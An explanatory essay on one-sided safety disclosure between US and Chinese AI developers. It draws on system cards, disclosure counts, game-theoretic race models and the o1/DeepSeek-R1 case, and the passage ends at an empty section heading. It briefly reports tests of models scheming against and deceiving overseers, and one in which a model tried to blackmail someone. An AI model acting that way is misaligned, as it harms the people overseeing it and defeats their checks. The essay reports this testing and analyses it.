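# Should US AI developers publish detailed safety results when Chinese developers publish few?

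## What American and Chinese developers publish, and why it is disputed

Companies usually publish a report around the time they release a large AI model. The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the safety tests the company ran and the protections it applied. (Google DeepMind calls it a "model card".) Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot more often publish a technical report, which explains how the company built the model and how it scores on benchmarks but may contain nothing about safety. Many of them also release open weights, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download the model's numerical parameters and run, test or alter the model.

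This difference has led to a dispute over one-sided disclosure, in which one competitor publishes its safety results and the other does not. Critics say American companies are informing rivals who share little in return. Defenders reply that a system card contains little a rival can use, and that publishing spreads from the companies that started it to others that were never obliged to follow, a process political scientists call norm diffusion.

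Most of the argument concerns one part of the card, the dangerous-capability evaluations. These test whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or could act outside human control. The effect of that help depends on who receives it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, compares what an attacker can already do to the existing rungs of a ladder, to which a model adds a few more. The same added help might be enough for a trained expert to succeed but leave a novice well short.

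Developers set the rules for interpreting test scores in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a test shows them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. The framework sets thresholds in advance, and each model's card then reports whether the model crosses them.

### Inside a system card

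Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the first half of 2026, has about ten pages on biological and chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, summarises them in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of experts grades nine developers. Anthropic's framework sets two thresholds for these weapons, one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Nine biologists and two chemists probed the model. Anthropic also tested it on long virology tasks, questions that combine text and images, evasion of the checks that DNA-synthesis firms run on orders, and a biological design task prepared with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Some of the tests used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, so that refusals would not lower the score.

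The experts found the model good at pulling together published research but weak on tasks that needed a new approach, and they thought it was overconfident about whether its own steps would work. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons. It acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether the model had reached the lower threshold, and it applied the stronger protections anyway.

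OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has more numbers. It covers 350 virology questions that the test's makers had kept off the internet, 108 questions on laboratory protocols with 19 PhD scientists as the comparison group, and a troubleshooting test built from 52 expert-written protocols, on which a scientist at the 80th percentile scores 36.4%. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for biology, below "Critical". SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests models, also ran outside evaluations. CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), helped replicate Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

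Cards vary greatly in length. In a November 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute cites test results as far in as page 148 of the Sonnet 4.5 card. Its citations for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, are all to pages 4 to 6.

### What comes with a Chinese model

Releasing open weights became central to Chinese practice early. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Chinese laboratories rushed to respond to ChatGPT after its launch in late 2022, and many began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They then published weights of their own, often with papers that give more engineering detail than anything the closed American companies publish. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, describes the architecture, the low-precision arithmetic used in training and the total computing time of about 2.8 million GPU-hours. No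 leading American developer has published comparable detail about a current flagship model.

Benchmark scores are the other standard element. Z.ai, a Beijing company, introduced its GLM-5.2 model in 2026 with a post about its performance on long tasks. CAISI then tested the model in mathematics, software engineering and science, and placed the results on a chart that tracks the most capable American and Chinese models over time. Outsiders can therefore learn how capable such a model is if someone tests it, but it is harder for them to establish what the developer knew about its dangers at release.

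SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published the fullest count of Chinese developers' safety disclosures in *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* in October 2026. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety-evaluation results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had such results available at or before launch. Another ten releases came with a claim of safety testing but no figures, and three more had safety testing mentioned only in press or investor accounts. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for the remaining 813.

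The definition is fairly strict. It excludes company-wide pledges, which give no information about a particular model, and bare statements that a company tested a model thoroughly. That standard seems right here, because a rival or a regulator cannot use such a statement.

The denominator is more debatable, because SemiAnalysis counted every model size and every dated snapshot as a release. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of 2024 came in seven main sizes, each in a raw and a chat-tuned version, which makes fourteen entries. If Alibaba had published a full safety evaluation of only the largest chat model, it would have scored one in fourteen, about 7%, even though the largest model's dangers matter most. The count also starts in 2021, before dangerous-capability tests were routine anywhere. Both choices lower the percentage. They may also explain part of the gap between the large companies, with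 results for 11 of 540 releases (2%), and the start-ups, with 20 of 317 (6%), if the large companies issue more variants of each model. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it gives no American percentage for comparison.

These qualifications don't change the overall picture. Even if each published result covered a family of ten variants, the share would still be only about a third. The figure for results at launch is more informative, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a result published months later cannot affect the decision to release.

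A company that publishes no safety results may still have tested its models. Chinese rules require companies to submit security assessments to regulators, but not to the public, before a public launch. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme in which CAICT, a state research institute, invites companies to register their models, tests them over the summer, then issues certificates and publicises results. One Chinese institution, Shanghai AI Lab, has published detailed frontier-risk tests. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and the lab's researchers could not rule out that most of the models they examined belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A company that tests privately is more responsible than the count of published results suggests. Private testing does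 not resolve the complaint about one-sided disclosure, however, because American developers cannot use results that only regulators see.

### The same comparison, test by test

The Future of Life Institute's table of November 2025 lists the dangers that each company reported testing for in one flagship model. The row on AI research and development covers tests of whether a model could speed up the building of its own successors, and the row on scheming covers tests of whether a model deceives the people overseeing it.

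| Danger | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta (Llama 4) | xAI (Grok 4) | DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6), Alibaba (Qwen3-Max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests and methods | Claim of testing, no details | Tests and methods | Nothing |
| Cyberattack | Tests and methods | Scope and outline of method | Tests and methods | Nothing |
| AI research and development | Tests and methods | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
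| Scheming and misalignment | Tests and methods | Nothing | Tests and methods | Nothing |

The right-hand column is slightly unfair to Z.ai and DeepSeek. Z.ai said it ran its final safety evaluations on the version it released, though it didn't name any of these dangers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the American models in the table came out.

By July 2026 the picture had changed less than one might expect. In the institute's new grades for risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, the leading French developer, all failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its worries. This is a reason to treat the letter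 grades with caution, but it matters less for the table above, which records only whether a test appears in a public document.

The grades suggest that only some American companies publish detailed safety results. Three companies, all American-owned, publish dangerous-capability results in depth. Among other developers, nationality is less useful for predicting how much a company discloses. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba is more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai answered the institute's survey of company practice while xAI did not.

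Even the three leaders have lapsed. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no card at all, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and its card is dated 20 August. Newer gaps concern what the documents leave out. The institute's reviewers found in 2026 that xAI had published no data on AI research and development for Grok 4.1, and that almost no company obtains a properly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. It was the only company to disclose anything on this point, which illustrates how disclosure can draw criticism that less open companies avoid.

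### The case against one-sided disclosure

Nobody prominent seems to have published the argument against one-sided disclosure in full. It has to be assembled from people who hold parts of it. Stated as premises, it runs:

1. A system card tells a rival something the rival would not otherwise have known.
2. The rival can act on that information.
3. The rival publishes nothing comparable in return.
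4. The resulting loss is larger than the benefit of publishing.

If all four hold, American developers should publish less, or show their results only to governments, or publish only when their competitors do. (Stopping altogether is no longer a free choice, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.)

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, came closest to a theoretical statement of the issue in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written before language models had system cards. He argued that the effects of openness depend on what a developer is open about. Openness about safety measures and goals seemed beneficial to him. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race so close that a leader who slowed down for safety would lose.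 A system card contains both kinds of information, because it describes a model's protections and reports test scores that show its capabilities.

OpenAI acted on something like the first two premises in 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld the model's architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing both the competitive landscape and safety. The same document included a system card. OpenAI evidently thought that describing how it built GPT-4 would help competitors in a way that describing the model's dangers would not.

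In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even a temporary American lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems will help to build better AI systems. If so, anything that shortens the lead could cause a large loss. Amodei was writing about chips, and Anthropic went on publishing some of the longest system cards in the industry, so he presumably doubts that the cards shorten the lead by much.

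Developers already apply reciprocity to other safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that will not pause alone could ask why it should publish safety results alone. But a developer that publishes a card gives up only what readers can extract from it, not the months of progress it would lose by pausing.

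### Three things a rival can learn

How much a reader can learn from a disclosure depends on whether it shows that something can be done (existence information), how well it is done (level information) or how to do it (method information).

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. This was existence information, meaning knowledge that something can be done. Laboratories that had doubted a language model could do this could now move money and staff to the work without the risk that the whole line of research was a dead end. Such information doesn't stay secret for long, because everyone learns it once a company sells access to the model or a second company matches it.

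The troubleshooting test in the GPT-5.5 card is an example of level information. A rival that runs the same test, or a similar one, can work out how far behind it is. Cards sometimes reveal the level of other models too. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos Preview on both parts of the biological design task, and so ranked two of its own models on a skill that few outsiders could have measured. It is not obvious how a rival would respond to level information. A company that finds itself far behind might give up, or might cut its own testing to catch up.

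Information about methods would be the most valuable of all, but nearly all of it in a system card concerns how to measure a model rather than how to make one. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic described simulated computer networks of 25 to 50 machines, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, and the tools the model had for attacking them. A competent team could use that description to build a similar test, but not to build Sonnet 4.5.

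Descriptions of elicitation are a partial exception. To find out how much a model can do, testers try to get its best performance by using software tools, longer reasoning time or carefully chosen examples in the prompt. The same techniques make a model more useful to paying customers, so a detailed account of them could help a competitor improve its product. The techniques listed in the institute's tables are mostly generic (a sandbox, a terminal, extended thinking), and engineers everywhere already know them. But a card that described a new and powerful technique could teach competitors something they didn't know.

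A rival looking for methods has better options than reading published safety results. One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs and requires access to the stronger model but no documents.

### The two replies

The reply that system cards reveal little follows from this. The best-known related argument, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, is broader. It addresses the fear that attention to AI safety in general will make America lose its lead, and finds the effect so small "that even the sign is uncertain". The essay is not about system cards, but if all safety work affects the race so little, publishing the results can hardly affect it more, unless publishing does some harm that testing does not.

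That possibility depends on what a rival would know without the card. If the model is on general sale, a rival would know nearly everything about which capabilities exist and a good deal about their level, because it can buy access and run its own tests, and the developer will have advertised the best scores. Leikeji, a Chinese technology outlet, treats the safety reports themselves as marketing. It observes that a ten-point gain on a benchmark attracts far less attention than the news that Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail someone in a test, and that the public takes a more dangerous model to be a more advanced one. If Leikeji is right, the publisher gets a commercial return that counts as a benefit under the fourth premise. Companies would also have reason to announce their most striking results with or without a card.

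The reply is weaker for models that a company has built but not put on sale, because rivals cannot test them and may have no reliable source other than the card. It is also weaker for tests that depend on private questions or rare expertise, since few rivals could repeat them.

Chinese developers publish few safety results, but their open weights and technical reports give American companies a great deal of information about how to build models, so the claim that nothing comes back also needs qualifying. American companies withhold this kind of information. Outsiders can also test an open model for dangers its developer did not report. Someone worried about the race should count both the safety results that American companies publish and the engineering information that Chinese developers publish. The engineering information is less reassuring to someone worried about an accident or attack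 involving a Chinese model.

Norm diffusion is a slower mechanism and harder to check. A published card gives other developers a template and gives graders such as the Future of Life Institute a standard to hold them to. There is some evidence that the practice spreads. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD (2025) analysed reports filed voluntarily under a G7 scheme by companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese firms NTT and Fujitsu. It names no Chinese developer. That is unsurprising for a G7 scheme, but it means the example only shows the practice spreading between allies, which is the easier case.

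The evidence for China itself is thinner. Shanghai AI Lab tested for cyberattack, biological and chemical risk, runaway AI research and scheming, which closely resemble the categories in American frameworks. But the SemiAnalysis count, taken more than three years after OpenAI published its card for GPT-4, is evidence on the other side. Signing international commitments has not done much either. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no published framework, and that they earned marks in that part of its index largely for having signed such commitments, which one of its reviewers dismissed as generic. Weaker norms can also spread. Another reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had undermined safety frameworks at every company.

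It is difficult to show that American disclosure causes Chinese developers to publish more. The institute notes that Chinese companies tend to follow regulators, and often adjust to draft rules and official guidance before any of it is binding. If more of them start to publish safety results, the reason may be the Chinese government rather than the example of American developers. Evidence for norm diffusion would include Chinese documents that borrow American tests and thresholds, or Chinese officials who cite American cards when they write their standards. The overlap in categories at Shanghai AI Lab is a modest example of such borrowing.

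The two replies conflict to some extent, because a system card too thin to teach a rival anything will not teach other developers much about testing. The conflict is limited because the methods in a card are mostly ways of measuring a model. An American developer that fears a careless Chinese release has reason to want Chinese companies to copy its tests, and loses little if they do. The same is not true of information about whether a capability exists and what level it has reached, so critics of system cards would have a stronger case if they focused on that information.

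## What formal models of a race say about informing a rival

The case against one-sided disclosure assumes that a rival can act on what it learns and that the resulting loss exceeds the benefit of publishing. Both assumptions depend on how competitors behave once they know how far ahead or behind they are. Game theorists have studied this behavior in models of technology races. The players in these models are abstract teams or states that differ greatly from companies like Anthropic and DeepSeek, but the models are still useful for identifying the conditions under which a published capability score would make a race more dangerous.

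### Racing to the precipice

The main model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

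A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters relative to safety. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That point seldom changes who wins if µ is 10, but it outweighs any difference in capability if µ is 0.5.

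The report works out the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

- **No team knows any capability, even its own.** All teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *e* × *s*. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at *s* = µ/(*en*).
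- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, and weak teams gamble.
- **Every team knows every capability.** Only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. At that level the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake.

(If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses total safety.)

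The last condition shows how knowing about rivals can lead teams to cut safety. A strong team that knows nothing about its rivals relies on its own strength, but if it learns that one is just behind, it has to give up precautions to stay in front. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster, however capable it is. Knowing that the gap is wide has the opposite effect, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead.

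Here is the overall risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the report's formulas.

| Weight of capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but it isn't realistic for companies that test their own models, so the last two columns are the ones to compare. Openness raises the risk in the first two rows, makes no difference in the third and lowers the risk in the fourth. The case for secrecy becomes stronger as µ grows. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if both know both. Secrecy is safer here because a careless winner emerges only when both teams are weak, while under openness one emerges whenever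 the teams are close in capability.

### When only the leader's capability is public

Critics of American system cards have in mind a race in which one team's capability is public and the other's is secret. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse that case, but the following illustration extends their model to it, with two teams, µ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.6. In a secret race it would choose a safety level of 0.8, giving it a score of 0.8. Now suppose it publishes its capability but keeps the same safety level. A rival with a capability of 1.0, which would have chosen a safety level of 0.5 and lost, can now work out the score to beat. It can win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%. A rival with a capability of 0.7 could not win even with no precautions, so publishing does no harm in that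 case.

A leader that understood the game would expect this and adjust. With an enmity of 1, the race is structured like a sealed-bid auction. Capability corresponds to what the prize is worth to a bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to the profit left over from a winning bid. If everyone knows what the prize is worth to one bidder, that bidder has to bid unpredictably, because the other would otherwise bid slightly more. The leader therefore chooses its safety level at random, between 0.32 and 0.8 in equilibrium. At 0.8 it is sure to beat the 40% of possible rivals whose capability is below 0.8, for an expected payoff of 0.32. It never goes below 0.32, because even a certain win would then give it less than that payoff. A rival with capability *c* above 0.8 responds with a safety level of (*c* − 0.8)²/*c*.

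The risk of disaster then depends on how far behind the rival is:

| Rival's capability | Leader's lead | Each knows only its own | Rival also knows the leader's | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 (small) | 20% | 66% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 20% | 55% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 (large) | 20% | 48% | 10% |
| Average of all possible rivals | | 18% | 53% | 41% |

When the lead is small, publication leads both teams to cut safety. The rival, with a capability of 1.5, lowers its safety level from 0.75 to 0.33, and the leader takes more risk to stay ahead.

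When the lead is large, the rival learns that it cannot win. The rival has published nothing, so the leader doesn't know this and keeps cutting safety in case the rival is close. The risk is 48%, compared with 10% if both sides publish. In this example, one-sided disclosure has most of the disadvantages of openness but doesn't reassure the leader that the gap is large. This is the best support the critics can get from the model, and it is also an argument for persuading the other side to publish.

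The result depends on several strong assumptions, including maximum enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leader would choose total safety in a secret race and score 0.6. If it then published, the rival at 1.0 could win only by cutting its safety below 0.4. That rival values the leader's success at 0.5, so it would do better to let the leader win.

The illustration also assumes that the rival learns only from the publication and that the leader knows nothing about the rival. Neither assumption holds for models that are already available, because each side can test the other's models without a system card and get a fair idea of the gap. Publishing then brings the two sides closer to the case where each knows both sides' capabilities, in which the race is very dangerous if the lead is small but much less so if it is large. The illustration fits best when the leader describes a model that outsiders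 cannot use and the rival keeps its best model private.

### When luck affects who wins

In the Oxford model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of its structure but added luck. Two states compete, and the probability that the first one wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

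where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety (and the e here is the mathematical constant, not enmity). The number *m* measures decisiveness, meaning how reliably a lead turns into a win. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the Oxford one.

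Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous above it. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part in the outcome, so a state that cuts corners on safety gains little for the risk it takes. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close together quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, states adjust more slowly because much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble. Even at high decisiveness, openness may add little risk. At the same settings, the Oxford formulas, which apply when luck plays no part, give a risk of about 49.5% with either public or private knowledge.

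The article illustrates the model with historical races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. The article suggests that the Soviet leadership might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its real capabilities. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a competitor that was only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Each case has other plausible explanations, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it, but the missile example suggests that vague boasting can be worse than either silence or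 proof.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others (2021) in which a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A very hostile laggard may prefer a dangerous gamble to certain defeat.

Whether AI development is a decisive race is a matter of judgement. The article associates high decisiveness with technologies that build on existing ones, where everybody knows how effort turns into results. This seems to describe large language models today. Dario Amodei's argument that a temporary lead could become a lasting one also implies high enmity in the model's sense, because coming second would do so much harm to the loser. Someone who accepts both points has reason to worry about a disclosure that shows a small gap between the rivals. But the article does not settle whether a leader should publish, because it takes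 what each side knows as given and leaves voluntary disclosure to later research.

### What a rival can infer from silence

If one developer publishes and another does not, readers may still draw conclusions about the silent one. The economic theory of this dates from Grossman's 1981 paper *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, which gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by mentioning them. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Every seller except the worst therefore has a reason to disclose, which economists call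 unravelling.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, using what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. By this reasoning, voluntary publication shouldn't stay one-sided for long, because a developer with reassuring results would publish them to avoid being suspected of hiding bad ones.

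Most Chinese developers have stayed silent anyway, and the theory's assumptions suggest why. Grossman assumed that the seller knows the product's quality. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding information, and noted that he had not explored the alternative. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help with biological weapons has no result to conceal, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has run such a test.

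A simple example shows how much this weakens the inference. Suppose half of 100 developers have dangerous models. If all of them test and those with good results publish, every silent developer has a dangerous model. Now suppose that only 50 test, and that half of those find a danger and say nothing. The silent group then consists of these 25 and the 50 that never tested, 25 of which also have dangerous models. A silent developer now has a 67% chance of having a dangerous model, compared with 50% before anyone published. If almost nobody tests, readers can infer almost nothing from silence. Chinese developers publish results so rarely that it would be a mistake to treat one more release without them as an admission that the model is dangerous.

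*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) models managers who may have no information, or may have it and either disclose or withhold it. One sign that managers were withholding information is that they disclose it after investors learn bad news elsewhere, to show that things are not as bad as investors feared. A developer that published old test results soon after a critical outside evaluation would arouse the same suspicion. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), the seller begins with no information and decides whether to pay for a test. When sellers choose the tests themselves, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and a higher required standard can improve the information buyers receive. Competition alone therefore may not produce detailed safety reports.

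A race also differs from a shop because the results have more than one audience. A regulator would see a high score on a test of cyberattack skills as bad news, while a rival would see it as evidence of strength. A developer that publishes nothing could be hiding a dangerous model or a mediocre one, so a competitor and a safety official might draw opposite conclusions.

Silence from Anthropic or OpenAI would be more informative, because everybody knows that they run these tests. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows how this can hurt, using a security game in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can tell a potential attacker. If the defender is strong, the AI has to say so, because the attacker would take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. Silence therefore reveals that a defender is weak, and on average the defender does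 worse than if no such reports existed. Committing in advance to reveal nothing would avoid the problem. But American developers already have a habit of publishing, so it may be too late for their silence to be neutral.

### The cost of being checked

Critics who want publication to be reciprocal are in effect proposing an agreement, and each side would have to check that the other was keeping to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such agreements often fail. In their model, one state might arm and another wants assurance that it isn't. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring state could use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

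Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after 1991, although it had no weapons of mass destruction left to hide, because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit the building of large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which inspectors would have had to check. The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends partly on what else an inspection would reveal.

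In AI, the details an outsider needs to confirm that a competitor has tested a model properly also reveal how strong the model is. Those details are how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities and how well it performed. A promise about open weights would be easier to check than a promise about models used only inside a company. If developers could find a body that both sides trust, they could give it the full results and publish only a summary.

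A developer that publishes a system card without any agreement faces a worse tradeoff than the one Coe and Vaynman describe, because it accepts whatever loss of security comes with transparency and gets no assurance about its rival in return. The size of that loss depends on what the card contains, which the race models barely cover.

### More than one number

Both race models reduce capability to a single number and treat safety purely as a disadvantage, so publishing can only tell a rival where it stands in the race. A real system card also contains information about hazards and protections. The models leave this out because every team in them already knows exactly how much risk it takes by skipping precautions. A real developer may take a risk without deciding to, because it has never considered the danger.

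A small change to the Oxford model gives an estimate of the effect of such knowledge. If published information about protections meant that total safety took half a point off each team's score instead of a whole one, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For two teams at an enmity of 1, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 33% if each knows only its own capability. If the same publications also revealed both teams' capabilities, the risk would still fall, but only to 42%. Knowledge that makes a danger look more serious has a similar effect, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races generally become safer as states come to see a disaster as worse.

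They also examined races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, and found these more dangerous, partly because the loser tends to be the weaker and less careful side. This assumption is more realistic for open-weight models, because a developer that comes second still releases its model. A leader therefore has an interest in how carefully its rival works, even if the rival never catches up. Leaders might also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology competition named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, considers pacts in which a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology.

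The halved cost is an invented figure, and system cards probably reduce the cost by less than half. They give more detail on how to find a danger than on how to remove it, and many protections, such as filters on what users can ask, don't work on open-weight models.

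## OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and distillation: where rivals got their information

The race models treat a competitor as either knowing something or not, and leave out how it finds out. One well-documented case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released a rival, R1, and published its weights and training method. OpenAI had issued a system card with o1, so it is possible to compare what DeepSeek could have learned from the card with what it could have learned elsewhere.

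### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

A language model can often solve a harder problem if it first writes out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two plots of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. One showed accuracy rising as OpenAI used more computing power for training, and the other showed it rising as the finished model used more on each question. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* points out that the second gain was steady on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of computing power added about the same number of points. Developers had until then improved their models mainly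 by training larger ones on more text, and the plots showed that they could also use more computing power for reinforcement learning and for answering each question.

The post also gave plenty of scores. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12% of the AIME problems. The full o1 solved 74% at the first attempt, 83% with a consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The version on sale, o1-preview, solved only 45%. OpenAI did not release the full model until December, so for almost three months its rivals had to rely on the company's own claims about how good it was.

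In the system card, OpenAI described the safety tests it had run and rated the model's risks under its Preparedness Framework. It also included some of the results in the launch post. On a difficult set of harmful prompts, for example, o1-preview responded safely 93% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. OpenAI attributed such improvements to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them.

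OpenAI withheld o1's chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and a wish to keep the raw reasoning unedited so that the company could monitor it.

| Where a rival could look | What it could learn | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Risk ratings and scores on safety tests | Level |
| System card and launch post | Reasoning about safety rules makes a model harder to trick | Existence, with an outline of method |
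| Launch post (text) | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought greatly improves reasoning | Existence, with an outline of method |
| Launch post (plots) | More computing power keeps helping, both in training and in use | Existence, and a little about level |
| Launch post (scores) | How good the full o1 was before its release | Level |
| Using the product | How o1-preview did on the rival's own questions, and how long it took | Level |
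| The product's outputs | Correct answers and summaries of reasoning, ready for use as training data | A substitute for method |

The plots were probably the most useful to a competitor, because they showed that further spending on this line of research would improve performance. They revealed less about how much computing OpenAI had used, since the computing axes had no figures. But OpenAI published the plots in the launch post, not in the system card. The risk ratings showed only which broad band the model fell into on OpenAI's own scale.

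A model's outputs are hard to classify because they don't explain how the developer built the model, but a rival that trains its own model to produce similar outputs may not need to find out.

OpenAI said little about o1's method. It did not name the algorithm, describe the training questions or explain how it judged the answers. But part of the idea was already public. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the models as a specialised extension of "think step by step" prompting, which dates from a May 2022 paper. In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, three OpenAI researchers also discussed how o1 backtracks when it is stuck and how they discovered that longer thinking helps.

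### How DeepSeek trained R1

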